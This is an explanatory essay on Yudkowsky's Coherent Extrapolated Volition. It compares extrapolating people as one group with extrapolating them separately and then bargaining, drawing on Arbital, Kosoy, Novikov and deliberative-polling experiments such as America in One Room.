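# Extrapolating People Separately and Bargaining, or Extrapolating Them as One Group

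## What does it mean to extrapolate people separately or together?

Extrapolated volition is what a person or group would want if they knew more, thought longer and understood themselves better. The term is used in the debate over what goal to give an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that such a system should act where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree. The proposal is usually called CEV.

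In his collective design, the AI extrapolates people as members of one interacting group, which yields one output. Other proposals use a separate design, in which the AI works out the wishes of each person or nation individually, then combines the results through a bargain, a parliament or a division of resources.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and gives him box A has done what Fred asked but hasn't helped him. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

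That better-informed Fred is so similar to the real one that people skip the imagined step and say that Fred wants box B. The difference is larger for harder questions. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asks what Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of teaching before he could answer, including answers to moral questions that he cannot yet pose, and by then he might reject much of what his people believe. Some of his present wishes still bear on the question, though. He does not know what a solar system is, but he would not want a machine to fill it with paperclips.

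The gap can come from inner conflict as well as missing knowledge. Suppose Fred has decided to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If the AI extrapolates Fred in line with that hope, the resulting Fred is horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This conclusion depends on favoring one part of Fred over another. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference article that Yudkowsky and others last edited in August 2023, still leaves open which parts of a person should govern the rest.

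Yudkowsky thought that how far to trust such a construction depends on some rough quantities, which he expected to replace with better ones. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. Fred would accept box B at once, while a very distant wish would be incomprehensible to him. Spread measures how unpredictable the wish is, as when nothing known today settles whether someone will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle measures self-contradiction, as when someone would turn the banana down if it came but complain if it didn't.

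Yudkowsky does not recommend the practice to human helpers, because people extrapolate one another badly and have a strong urge to run other people's lives for their own good. A friend should stop at the point where Fred would no longer readily agree, and if Fred has heard the argument and still says no, the friend should accept that. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a machine, which might work from a complete reading of Fred's brain. But without a machine that predicts people much better than their friends can, the ordinary case against paternalism applies in full.

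### Why anyone would choose such a target

The obvious alternative is to have the AI do what people ask for now. Fred's request for box A is a small example of the problem with this, and a very powerful system would cause the same problem on a scale where nobody could undo the result.

Another alternative is a fixed list of principles. In Arbital's example, the ancient Greeks write one for a superintelligence and put glorious death in battle at the top. A list written today could look as bad to later generations, and it would almost certainly be incomplete. The philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake starts with life, consciousness and activity, has more than two dozen further entries, and still leaves things out. Yudkowsky warns that if human concern has 245 components and the programmers write down ten, the machine will override the other 235 whenever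 they get in its way, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them from harm. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a paper that shares its main title with Yudkowsky's, recommends building a system that finds out what goals we would want it to have on reflection, rather than coding in a moral theory.

There is also a political motive. Arbital describes two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other's figure go into an AI, and a figure in between would satisfy neither of them. They could still agree to give the AI sound rules for weighing evidence and let it work out the mass. Similarly, people with opposed moral views might agree on a procedure before anyone knows its result.

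The analogy is weaker than it looks because the electron has the same mass whoever measures it, whereas two people's extrapolated wishes may differ permanently. Arbital grants that people are unlikely to all be asking the same underlying moral question. If their wishes do differ, agreeing on a procedure would mean agreeing on how to live with the difference, and the details of the procedure would decide who gets what. Yudkowsky concedes part of this when he writes that handing the decision to humanity is still a decision. The programmers have to choose how the extrapolation starts, including whether to extrapolate people one at a time.

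### Two choices and four designs

Whether to extrapolate people "separately or together" involves two choices. The AI's designers must decide whether people influence one another during the extrapolation. If they do, the imagined, wiser Fred argues with his imagined neighbours, and he and they change their minds in response to each other. The designers must also decide whether the extrapolation produces a single verdict on what to do or a separate set of wishes for each person. Separate sets still need to be combined, which is an old problem outside AI. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) traces work on it through decision theory, social choice theory and the theory of voting.

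Neither choice fixes the other, so there are four possible designs.

| | One verdict | Many sets of wishes, still to be combined |
|---|---|---|
| **People influence one another** | Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal | Hypothetical: people reflect as a community, then each takes a seat in a bargain |
| **Each person reflects alone** | Hypothetical: the AI acts only on what separately extrapolated people turn out to share | Arbital's account, with a parliament as its model; Kosoy's 2021 proposal, with a bargain |

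Yudkowsky's paper goes in the top left. His description of CEV includes the condition that we "had grown up farther together", which he explains by ruling out the person you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. People predictably affect one another, and he wants the extrapolation to include the social forces that make them kinder. On the other choice, he wants agreement among the extrapolated wishes of a whole population to produce one final decision. His rules of coherence require that agreement to be strong and settled, and not offset by strong disagreement.

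The Arbital article uses the name CEV for something different. It extrapolates people by supposing that they know everything the AI knows, think as fast as the AI while considering all the arguments, and know themselves perfectly, with better self-control. The list leaves out growing up together, perhaps only for brevity, since the article presents the list as a rough statement. But the rest of the article also treats volitions as belonging to individuals. It gives Alice, Bob and Carol each an extrapolated volition, weights these volitions equally, and uses the moral parliament, in which delegates for different views negotiate and vote, as a model for reconciling them. The article therefore fits mostly in the bottom right. However, its opening definition has the AI act to the extent that most people, once extrapolated, would want the same things, and a design based on that definition alone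 would belong in the bottom left.

In the 2021 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, an AI would learn the values of each person alive at its launch and then choose an outcome by cooperative bargaining among them. The individual step involves less growth than in either version of CEV. Kosoy takes a person's values to be the ones that make that person look most like a rational agent, and thinks people largely have them already, so the AI would discover values more than develop them. The proposal is the clearest case of the separate design because it doesn't require anyone to be persuaded to change their mind.

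The two hypothetical designs show that two objections to the collective design have to be answered separately. Fear of social pressure is an objection to the shared reflection, while fear of being overruled by a majority is an objection to the single verdict. Take a villager who wants her valley kept free of machines. If she reflects alone and the AI then acts only on what everyone turns out to want, nobody has influenced her convictions, but her wish is still dropped because few others share it. If she reflects with everyone else and then bargains, she can trade for whatever she still wants, for instance by giving up her claim on distant galaxies that mean little to her. But by then, a thousand conversations may have led her to stop caring about the valley.

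Real proposals don't separate the two approaches as cleanly as the table does. Yudkowsky's collective design begins with individuals. He told a reader that he had in mind a detailed model of each person's mind, and that the result should approximate what would happen if someone gave that person new knowledge, had them sit and think for a year, and looked at their opinions after fifty more years of growing up. His definition of coherence refers to agreement between "many extrapolated individual volitions". But he also wrote that the target is the volition of a population, not of any one person in it. The AI would try to approximate the result of modeling these minds and their interactions in detail, but it could use a cruder method if the fine detail of each person made no predictable difference to the overall result. He thought that something like a vote among individual volitions might or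 might not emerge from the process.

Extrapolating people separately still includes part of what happens when they are extrapolated together. A person who knows everything the AI knows, and has considered every argument, knows what the neighbours would say. But the neighbours don't change their views in response, and no common opinion forms that either side must live with. The two designs mix more clearly if each party, meaning whoever has a seat in the bargain, is a nation. Someone then has to decide how to extrapolate a nation, and one natural way is to let its citizens reflect together, which makes the design collective within each nation and separate between nations.

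### The parts of a bargaining problem

An AI that holds many sets of wishes needs a way to choose one course of action from them. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem. In an example from Arbital, two people ask for juice, but their helper can bring only one kind. We'll call the two people Ana and Ben and give them invented numbers.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| No juice | 0 | 0 |
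| Tomato | 3 | 3 |
| Orange | 10 | 1 |
| Apple | 6 | 6 |
| Lemonade | 1 | 10 |

The rows are the feasible outcomes, meaning those that could actually happen. Lotteries over them also count as feasible, so the helper may toss a coin between orange and lemonade. For the kind of AI Yudkowsky has in mind, each row would be an entire future for the world.

The numbers are utilities, which measure how strongly each party prefers one outcome to another. The utility of a lottery is the average of its prizes' utilities, weighted by their chances. The coin toss therefore has a utility of 5.5 for both Ana and Ben. The zero and the unit of each column are arbitrary, so multiplying every number in Ben's column by ten would leave his preferences unchanged. The two sixes beside apple juice therefore do not show that Ana and Ben would enjoy it equally, and any method that compares gains across people needs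 some other basis for the comparison. In the separate design, the numbers come from each party's extrapolated wishes, so Fred's column would rank box B above box A whatever he said he wanted.

Real people's preferences do not always fit such a column. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No set of numbers can match all three preferences. The AI could offer all three toppings at once and see which one the person takes, or measure which they would enjoy most. It could also extrapolate what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. A design that extrapolates people separately therefore needs extrapolation to make each person's wishes consistent, as well as better informed, before any bargaining can start.

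The disagreement point is what each party gets if no bargain is struck. In the table, it is no juice, which is worth zero to both. Sometimes circumstances fix the disagreement point, and sometimes the parties do. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes players who each choose a fallback strategy in case talks fail, and the two strategies together determine what each player gets. Changing the disagreement point can change the outcome. If the helper would bring Ana her orange juice without a deal, every other row would leave her worse off, so she would have no reason to accept any of them, and Ben would get only 1. For the AI case, Kosoy first suggested that disagreement means everyone dies, assuming that the alternative to a well-designed AI is a lethal one.

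An outcome is efficient, or Pareto efficient, if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Tomato juice, which gives each party 3, and the coin toss, which gives each 5.5, are inefficient because apple would give each of them 6. The other three rows, orange, apple and lemonade, are all efficient, but Ana and Ben would rank them in opposite orders. Choosing one of them requires a further rule, such as the Nash solution or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and each such rule is based on a different idea of a fair split.

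## Why might humanity be extrapolated as one group?

If people were extrapolated separately, the programmers would have to pick a bargaining rule before the bargaining started, and the parties might never be able to change it. This is Yudkowsky's main reason for extrapolating humanity as one group. He also thinks that people improve one another, and that an AI might predict a whole population better than it predicts one person.

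### Growing up together

Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate people together rather than in isolation, but to include only the social influences they would want included. People pick up some tastes and ideas from others that they would rather not have, and he expects the process to leave some of these out. For instance, it might not search for the most appealing trash-talk television show.

This looks circular, because the wishes that decide which influences to admit are partly a product of those influences. Yudkowsky handles a similar problem about wisdom in stages. Asking how Fred would define wisdom if he were wiser already assumes a definition of wisdom, so the AI first asks how he would define it if he knew more and thought faster. It then asks what definition that wiser Fred would choose, and records at each stage how far the result has moved from present-day Fred. The AI could use the same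 method to choose the company Fred keeps. The results may eventually stop changing, but nothing guarantees that every starting point would lead to the same one.

Yudkowsky expects people who have grown up this way to agree more than people do now. Some quarrels rest on a factual mistake or a poor solution to a practical problem, and would end if people knew more or thought faster. Others rest on impulses that people would like to be rid of. In 2004 he also argued that opposing groups' hatreds work against each other, giving as examples Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and India and Pakistan. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up, like the light waves in a laser.

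That argument works only if hatreds come in opposed pairs. If ten peoples all hate an eleventh, their wishes add up too. Yudkowsky relies on knowledge and reflection to weaken such hatred before anyone counts it, but he offers no experimental evidence that reflecting together does this.

A group may also be easier to predict than a person. Yudkowsky worries that an AI might model someone in such detail that the model would be a conscious person. Banning such models might limit how well the AI could predict any individual, but across billions of people many of the errors would cancel out. He imagines an AI that is 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would find between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition, even if it couldn't predict which side a given person would take. This could be enough for what he calls emergency first aid, a limited set of measures that most people's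 extrapolated wishes would support.

A bargain needs more than an accurate average, because an error about Fred deprives him of his share even if an opposite error about his neighbour leaves the average unchanged. But the advantage of extrapolating people as one group comes from giving a single verdict, and it may shrink if they reflect together. If people influence one another, a small error about an early conversation could shift everybody's opinion in the same direction, and averaging their opinions would not remove the error. Yudkowsky thinks social interaction is probably no harder to predict than individual volition, but he doesn't argue for this.

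Yudkowsky's case for including all of humanity comes from a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and are careful enough to fear that they might be wrong. He asks what he would advise them to do, and what they would advise him to do, given that neither side would agree to program the other's creed into the AI. He thinks the terrorists would tell him to distrust his present self and extrapolate an Eliezer who had grown up with the rest of humanity. They would also tell him to include the whole world, since they couldn't persuade him to include only Islam. This is a good reason to include everyone, but a bargain in which every living person is represented would do that too.

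### What spread, muddle and distance do

The more unpredictable, self-contradictory or hard to explain an extrapolated wish is, the less the AI should act on it. Yudkowsky calls a wish medium-distance if Fred would need long education and argument to accept it, but would then find it obvious in hindsight. Such wishes fall between those Fred would accept at once and those he could make no sense of. Fred's horror at the plan to kill Steve is a medium-distance wish.

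The three can affect one another. Fred's wish to be a better person can make him harder to predict, because if he hasn't decided what kind of person to become, that uncertainty may carry over into millions of later decisions. The wish can also make him easier to predict. In Yudkowsky's example, someone can't choose between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Either way, following the wish adds distance, and if the AI follows it far enough, it may arrive at a being too powerful and alien for the original person to understand.

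Muddle can come from a refusal to think. Suppose Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if it is, but would be indignant to find box A empty. No single action by a helper would satisfy him, so the AI can learn little from his wish about what to do.

Spread matters for the group as well as for each person. Humanity's future may depend on decisions it hasn't made yet, and Yudkowsky wants the AI to keep the options open and wait when it can't predict them. A young AI that finds too much spread and muddle should put the problem aside and call a programmer, or shut itself down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

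### How coherence rises and falls

Coherence is the strong and settled agreement that permits the AI to act. It rises as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It falls as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition lowers it less than clear opposition does. Yudkowsky wants coherence to be easier to counter than to create.

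Coherence therefore differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might offset a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. He gives no formula, but to illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mild preference counts 1, a strong one counts 8, and muddle halves a preference's weight. Among a hundred people, the sixty would contribute 30 in total and the ten would contribute 80.

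The coherence rule adds up the strength of different people's wishes, so it needs a common scale for measuring them. The utilities in a bargaining problem have no common scale, and some bargaining rules don't need one. Yudkowsky suggests only two things to measure, emotional strength and settled philosophy. These can give different results, as when someone calmly holds a view that they have thought through for decades.

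A rule that gives more weight to stronger feelings gives people a reason to strengthen theirs. Novikov (2022), in *Humanity as an entity*, asks what would happen if groups altered themselves to care enormously about one issue in order to influence the AI. A fixed method of adding up wishes would count these manufactured wishes at full strength. He would have the AI ask people how to handle such cases, and he expects them to say that only genuine changes in values should count. Yudkowsky's definition has a similar check, since it includes only the desires that a person would want their volition to include. But that check depends on each person's own wishes, and the members of such a group would want their new passion included, so only other people's wishes could reduce its influence.

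### Why blocking takes less agreement than steering

Coherence measures how far people agree, and influence is what the AI does as a result. Yudkowsky holds that the AI should need little agreement to rule out a narrow slice of the possible future, but a great deal to steer humanity into one.

Suppose there are a thousand possible futures. An AI that steers people into one of them rules out the other 999, so it makes sense to demand more agreement for that than for ruling out a single future. The same reasoning applies to a prohibition that leaves only a few futures open, since it restricts people nearly as much as a command.

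Yudkowsky wants distance, spread and muddle to weaken a "do this" faster than they weaken a "don't", which makes the asymmetry stronger. He imagines an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves will attach a huge value to cheesecake, for no reason that anyone alive can understand. He thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have, but not to fill their lives with cheesecake now. If the prediction is wrong, the ban will have done people very little harm, whereas reorganising the world around cheesecake would have done them a lot.

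The rule is harder to apply than the example suggests, because someone has to decide how wide a slice is. A ban on altering human genes closes off one line of research, but also every future in which people have altered themselves, which might be most possible futures. Yudkowsky doesn't say how to measure width, and people who disagree about the ban would probably also disagree about how wide it is.

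The rule also depends on extrapolating people before the AI listens to their objections. Yudkowsky, discussing whether anyone should inspect the result in advance, imagines showing Americans of 1800 the country as it was in 2000. He expects that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An AI that gave special weight to their unextrapolated objections would have prevented such marriages. If they would have dropped the objection after learning more and living among the people concerned, the same rule applied after extrapolation would have done no harm. Giving objections special weight is therefore safe only if extrapolation has removed those that people would later be ashamed of.

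### Yudkowsky makes his own rules provisional

Yudkowsky changed his mind about these rules while writing the paper. He says this took two days, and he left both the rules and the change of mind in the published version to show that he was still working on the problem.

Yudkowsky had been treating two tasks as one. CEV could be a lasting arrangement for people to live under, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live". Or it could be an initial dynamic, the process that the AI runs first to find out what humanity would like to replace it with. The replacement might be another way of extrapolating people, a legislature, a constitution or something that isn't an AI at all. He decided that CEV should be an initial dynamic, and that anything needed only for a pleasant permanent arrangement should be left out.

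One extra he mentions is that the AI should set a few background rules for the world rather than manage the details of people's lives. Another is that people should be able to learn and understand all the rules. He likes both ideas but leaves them out because they are guesses that add complexity, and because adding a rule later is often easier than removing one that everything else depends on.

He then put the rules of coherence and influence in the same category. If any large change needs very wide agreement, so does replacing the programmers' first attempt, and humanity could be stuck with a poor process that most people would like to change. So he suggested that a strong enough win might be allowed to rewrite the process completely, without a political compromise. The original rules could still appear at the start, but only if they didn't get in the way of finding better ones. He doesn't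 say how strong the win would have to be.

Yudkowsky's reason applies directly to bargaining. He would be happy to live in a world where people had to compromise over ordinary rules, but he doesn't want to require compromise over the rules for making rules. He observes that compromise is one of those higher rules, and that a requirement to compromise is "almost impossible to get rid of" if people must compromise over how to remove it. Anyone who benefits from the requirement can use it to block its removal.

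Letting a large enough bloc replace the whole process makes the process easier to correct, but it also removes a safeguard. The requirement for wide agreement, with extra weight for objections, would have stopped a bare majority from doing as it liked. A bloc that can replace the process can drop that requirement whenever it wants.

### The argument that only the collective choice is reversible

Yudkowsky thinks that acting on each person's own extrapolated wishes would be a bad way for the AI to start, though it might be a good arrangement to end up with. Under that arrangement, people who wanted to be bound by the majority could choose that for themselves.

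Yudkowsky argues that before an AI can serve people individually, it needs rules that define who counts as an individual, where one person's sphere ends and another's begins, and what happens when two wishes conflict. These rules don't come from any individual's wishes and can't be changed by them, so the programmers would have to get them right permanently on the first attempt. A collective process makes one decision on behalf of everybody, and that decision can be about the rules themselves. If people would prefer to live under individual volitions, the collective process can set that up and then withdraw. Yudkowsky calls this a "one-way hatch" because people can go from the collective arrangement to the individual one but can't come back.

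He gives the example of whether chimpanzees should count. Under the collective design, the programmers start with the humans alive today, and humanity's extrapolated wishes can add chimpanzees in the next round. Under an individual design, the programmers' own list of individuals would be final. Yudkowsky raises a similar difficulty about infants, who may not yet have any wish to grow up.

The collective process should also give way to ordinary choice as people mature. Yudkowsky thinks direct voting is a bad idea for now because people's decisions often conflict with their volitions. He expects this conflict to shrink as people learn more and grow wiser, until a direct vote could settle what the AI does. He thinks this would need no special provision, because an extrapolation of people who already understand their choices would match those choices.

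Christian Rovner, a reader whose questions Yudkowsky printed in the paper, objected to this argument. He disliked the idea that a majority of extrapolated people could coerce the rest. He said he wanted a minority's view of its rights to have power only over the members of that minority, not over him. Yudkowsky answered that this was already an individual design, and that by building it in, Rovner would be choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf. When Rovner replied that libertarianism is about not imposing things on other people, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and refuse to impose libertarianism on humankind.

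Yudkowsky did not claim to have refuted Rovner's moral view. He wrote that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a starting point that allows coercion, and he can't excuse it by arguing that the starting point is reversible. He wants to keep the choice open because he is unsure whether libertarianism is correct. He also said that he would favour starting with individuals if it were possible to go from there to a collective process but not back. His preference therefore rests on a factual claim about which changes are possible, which needs testing in both directions.

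### Could separate parties build a joint process?

The claim is strongest against the design Yudkowsky had in mind, in which the AI serves each individual within fixed rules. It is weaker against a bargain, in which the parties choose among entire futures for the world. Some of those futures contain an assembly, a constitution or a shared process of reflection that can change the rules, and the parties can choose such a future if enough of them would benefit.

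To see what a party who objects can do, suppose Ana and Ben would gain from a joint assembly, but Carla expects it to outvote her. The utilities in this example are invented.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the first rules | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Joint assembly | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Joint assembly with guarantees for Carla | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The Nash solution is the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. This example leaves the guarantees aside for now. If everyone dies without a deal, keeping the first rules gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 and the assembly gives 8 × 8 × 4 = 256. The Nash solution is therefore the assembly, although Carla would rather keep the first rules. But if the first rules stay in force until the parties agree to change them, they are the disagreement point. Carla can then refuse the assembly,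 because it would give her 4 and she already has 5.

In both cases, the bargain chooses the assembly with guarantees when that option is available. It gives 294 when the alternative is death, and it leaves all three better off than the first rules do. Ana and Ben get Carla to accept the change by offering the guarantees. So separate parties can build a joint process, and a single objector can stop them only if the fallback already suits her and nothing they can offer would change her mind. That might be true of someone who objects to joint government on principle.

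A bargain struck before the AI is launched could include a way to amend the rules, because at that point everyone may have a great deal to lose from failure. If the parties leave amendment for later, those whom the existing rules favour can refuse to change them, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised in his remark about compromise.

In an online exchange about her 2021 proposal, Kosoy defends giving future people no say in the bargain. She argues that the AI can reliably identify only existing people, and that the launch needs only their support. If existing people care about future people, she says, the bargain will reflect that concern.

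A commenter was not sure this would be enough. Suppose 90% of the original parties want a series of bargains that would admit future people as they come into existence, while the other 10% will accept this only if they keep their own bargaining power in every later round. The commenter feared that power would accumulate among those who refuse to share it, even though most of the original parties had wanted it to be shared.

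To illustrate the fear, suppose that in each round a tenth of the power still being shared passes to newcomers who refuse to share it further. After ten rounds, people willing to share would hold about 35% of all power, and after twenty rounds about 12%. The commenter concluded that any provision for including future people would have to be there from the start.

Kosoy replied that, roughly speaking, the 10% would keep their 10% forever. She thought this was acceptable in return for their support and was not sure any workable alternative avoided worse problems. Her figure holds if the refusers stay a fixed group, but the commenter's worry applies only if their share grows.

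The commenter then gave the best answer to the objection. If people could design a mechanism that served the parties better, the parties should find it in the first bargain. If they would not choose it there, either the idea made no sense or the 10% rejected it, in which case writing it in beforehand would lose their support. Kosoy added that her proposal has no series of bargains, because in the mathematical ideal a single bargain decides the outcome permanently.

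The answer shows that bargainers can think ahead, but not that they would choose the same institutions as a group that could decide together. The parties compare a new mechanism with its rivals in the first bargain, which uses the original list of parties and the original rule for combining their wishes. If the programmers chose either badly, the mistake affects which replacement the parties select. And the 10% keep their power because the bargain needs their consent, even if everyone else would later regret giving it to them.

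### Could a majority close the way back?

The other half of the claim is that a collective process can always become individual. It has the power to do so, but the people who want the change may be unable to make it happen. Suppose 95% of extrapolated humanity want a common way of life and 5% want to live under their own rules. The 5% can leave only if the process allows it, and under the provisional rules a strong enough majority can stop them.

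The majority can also change who is included. Yudkowsky accepts that 80% of humanity might use the process to disenfranchise the other 20%, and he declines to add a rule against it. The excluded people's wishes would then no longer affect the process, so they couldn't use it to get back in. The remaining members could readmit them, but those members would be the people who voted for the exclusion or their successors.

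Even a well-meaning majority might impose permanent rules. Yudkowsky guesses that the first successor to CEV would include a bill of rights, and that people might make it binding on every later system, even if humanity changed its mind. He leaves such a bill out of the starting design because he expects he would get at least three of any ten rights wrong. Extrapolated humanity might choose its rights more wisely than he would. But if it made them permanent, later generations would live under rules they could not change, which is what he wanted to spare everyone.

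A collective process may also be unable to undo the programmers' choice of a starting definition of volition. Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final definitions, each of which approves of itself. The extrapolated group would then endorse whichever starting point the programmers had chosen and see no reason to reverse the choice, even though it had determined the result. He is willing to accept this as long as the result is a good place to live.

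Novikov tries to reduce the effect of the starting point by letting the AI revise more of it. He pictures humanity as a single entity that contains everyone's conflicting desires and works out for itself how to handle them. He argues that an AI that can't change how it combines values would have to keep its makers' first guess forever. He also objects that CEV fixes too much in advance, because it requires extrapolation and coherence by definition, even though people might prefer to keep some of their contradictions or to stop being extrapolated at a certain point.

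The complaint is partly unfair to Yudkowsky, because his definition lets the process rewrite or replace itself and he had already made the coherence rules provisional. Novikov also admits that the AI needs some starting method for resolving conflicts or it will never produce an answer, and that the entity's initial design affects what it comes to want. A commenter on his essay doubted that an AI would be any better at choosing a method for settling disputes than at settling the disputes themselves. If the starting method is biased, the AI will still be using it when it asks people whether to keep that method.

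### The same argument about whom to include

Arbital later applies the chimpanzee argument about reversibility to the question of whether to extrapolate animals along with people. Including all mammals from the start carries an added risk, because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange and could outvote human ones, making a mistake permanent. If people ought to include mammals, extrapolated people can decide to do so later.

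But the same argument also applies to groups smaller than humanity. As Arbital acknowledges, the people who build the AI could use it to extrapolate only themselves. They might be wrong to include everyone else, and other people's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. If including everyone is right, the AI can still do so by following the builders' extrapolated wishes. On grounds of reversibility alone, the safest starting group is therefore the smallest one whose judgment the builders trust, presumably themselves.

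Arbital avoids this conclusion by appealing to fairness and politics. Living people who might support or resist the project have a claim that animals don't press, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary that people could agree on without conflict. That may be a good answer, but it is a different kind of reason. It also supports extrapolating people separately, because people who don't trust one another may find it easier to accept a bargain in which each is represented than a process that a majority could take over.

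### What is left of the argument

Yudkowsky's argument succeeds against any design in which nobody can change the rules between individuals. If programmers divide the world into private domains and give nobody the power to redraw the boundaries, the programmers' mistakes will last even if everyone wants the boundaries moved.

This argument is weaker against a bargain over entire futures, because the parties could choose a future in which they can change the rules. The programmers' first choices would still influence which future the parties chose, but in the collective design, the first definition of volition also influences which successor people approve.

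The two designs differ in who can prevent a change. In a bargain, people who are content with their fallback can block a reform that nearly everyone wants. In the collective design, a large enough majority can refuse to release those who want to leave. Anyone who thinks the programmers' first rules will probably be bad has reason to prefer the collective design, since it can replace those rules without the consent of the people who benefit from them. The bargain is more attractive to someone who is more afraid of what a majority would do with that power. Yudkowsky considers being stuck a greater danger than being overruled. Appealing to reversibility can't settle which is worse, because a minority that has lost its place in the process is also stuck.

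The argument also supports only one part of the collective design, which is reaching a single verdict for everyone. The power to rewrite the rules comes from that verdict and doesn't require people to influence one another during the extrapolation. An AI could extrapolate each person alone and then replace its own rules if enough of them turned out to want that. The case for having people grow up together depends on whether company would make them wiser and kinder.

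## Does reflecting together change what people come to value?

If Fred would end up with the same wishes alone as he would among his neighbours, and so would everyone else, the two designs would differ only in how they combined people's wishes. Nobody can extrapolate a person, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which ordinary people discuss a question and researchers compare their opinions before and after.

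Political scientists who run these experiments have a concept close to extrapolated volition. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call it a "full-consideration" attitude, meaning what someone would think with unlimited information and unlimited reflection. Discussion might move people towards such attitudes, but it might also make a group's members more alike, push them towards an extreme, or let some dominate the rest. These changes aren't always distortions, because members may grow more alike when they all notice the same good argument.

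### Like-minded groups become more extreme

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, studied 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The residents of each city met in their own groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. The gap between the two cities grew significantly, according to the working-paper version (Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie), while differences of opinion within the groups shrank.

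Sunstein (2000) had already described this pattern, which psychologists call group polarisation, and attributed it to two causes. In a room full of liberals, most of the arguments people offer are liberal, so even a member who weighs them fairly will become more liberal. People also compare their views with those of the others and adjust them to fit in.

The first cause wouldn't affect someone who had already considered every argument, like the extrapolated person in Arbital's account, but the second could still affect fully informed people if they reflected together. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010), in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, found that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion, so people weren't just saying what their group wanted to hear. But someone who has absorbed a group's pressure will also repeat the new opinion in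 private, so anonymous statements can't show whether pressure or argument changed their mind.

The Colorado researchers chose like-minded groups on purpose, so their result is weak evidence of what all of humanity would conclude together. It is more relevant to the mixed design in which each nation's citizens reflect together and the nations then bargain. On any subject where most of a nation already agrees, shared reflection might make its position more extreme and leave the nations further apart.

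### A moderated weekend brings opponents closer

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with a very different mix of people. It was a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public learns about an issue and discusses it before answering a survey. For this poll, called America in One Room, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same time, without the briefings or discussions.

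The voters stayed in the same small groups all weekend, with about 13 people in each on average. They had briefing papers with arguments for and against each proposal, and they questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Moderators brought up arguments from both sides and kept their own views to themselves. The groups took no votes, and everyone gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

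Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 as extremely polarised, because many Democrats started at one end of the scale, many Republicans started at the other, and most members of each party leaned towards their party's end. After the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer on 22 of the 26. On 19, the parties had moved significantly closer or ended up on the same side. These are the averages for six of the proposals.

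| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87, 1.84 | 7.52, 5.72 | 5.65, 3.88 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
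| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10, 7.94 | 3.50, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The two parties often moved in the same direction. Both became less supportive of the savings bond, and the midpoint between their averages fell from 4.75 to 2.43, below the Republicans' starting average. Both became more supportive of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, and the midpoint rose above the Democrats' starting average. No compromise between the original averages would have produced either result. If extrapolated people changed their minds in this way, a bargain among people who had first reflected together could reach an outcome that a bargain among the same people extrapolated separately would not.

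People who started at 0 or 10 could only move inward, so some of them would have given milder answers the second time even without discussion. Comparison with the control group accounts for this, and among these people the parties still moved significantly closer on all 26 proposals. But on the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarised, the parties moved significantly closer on only five.

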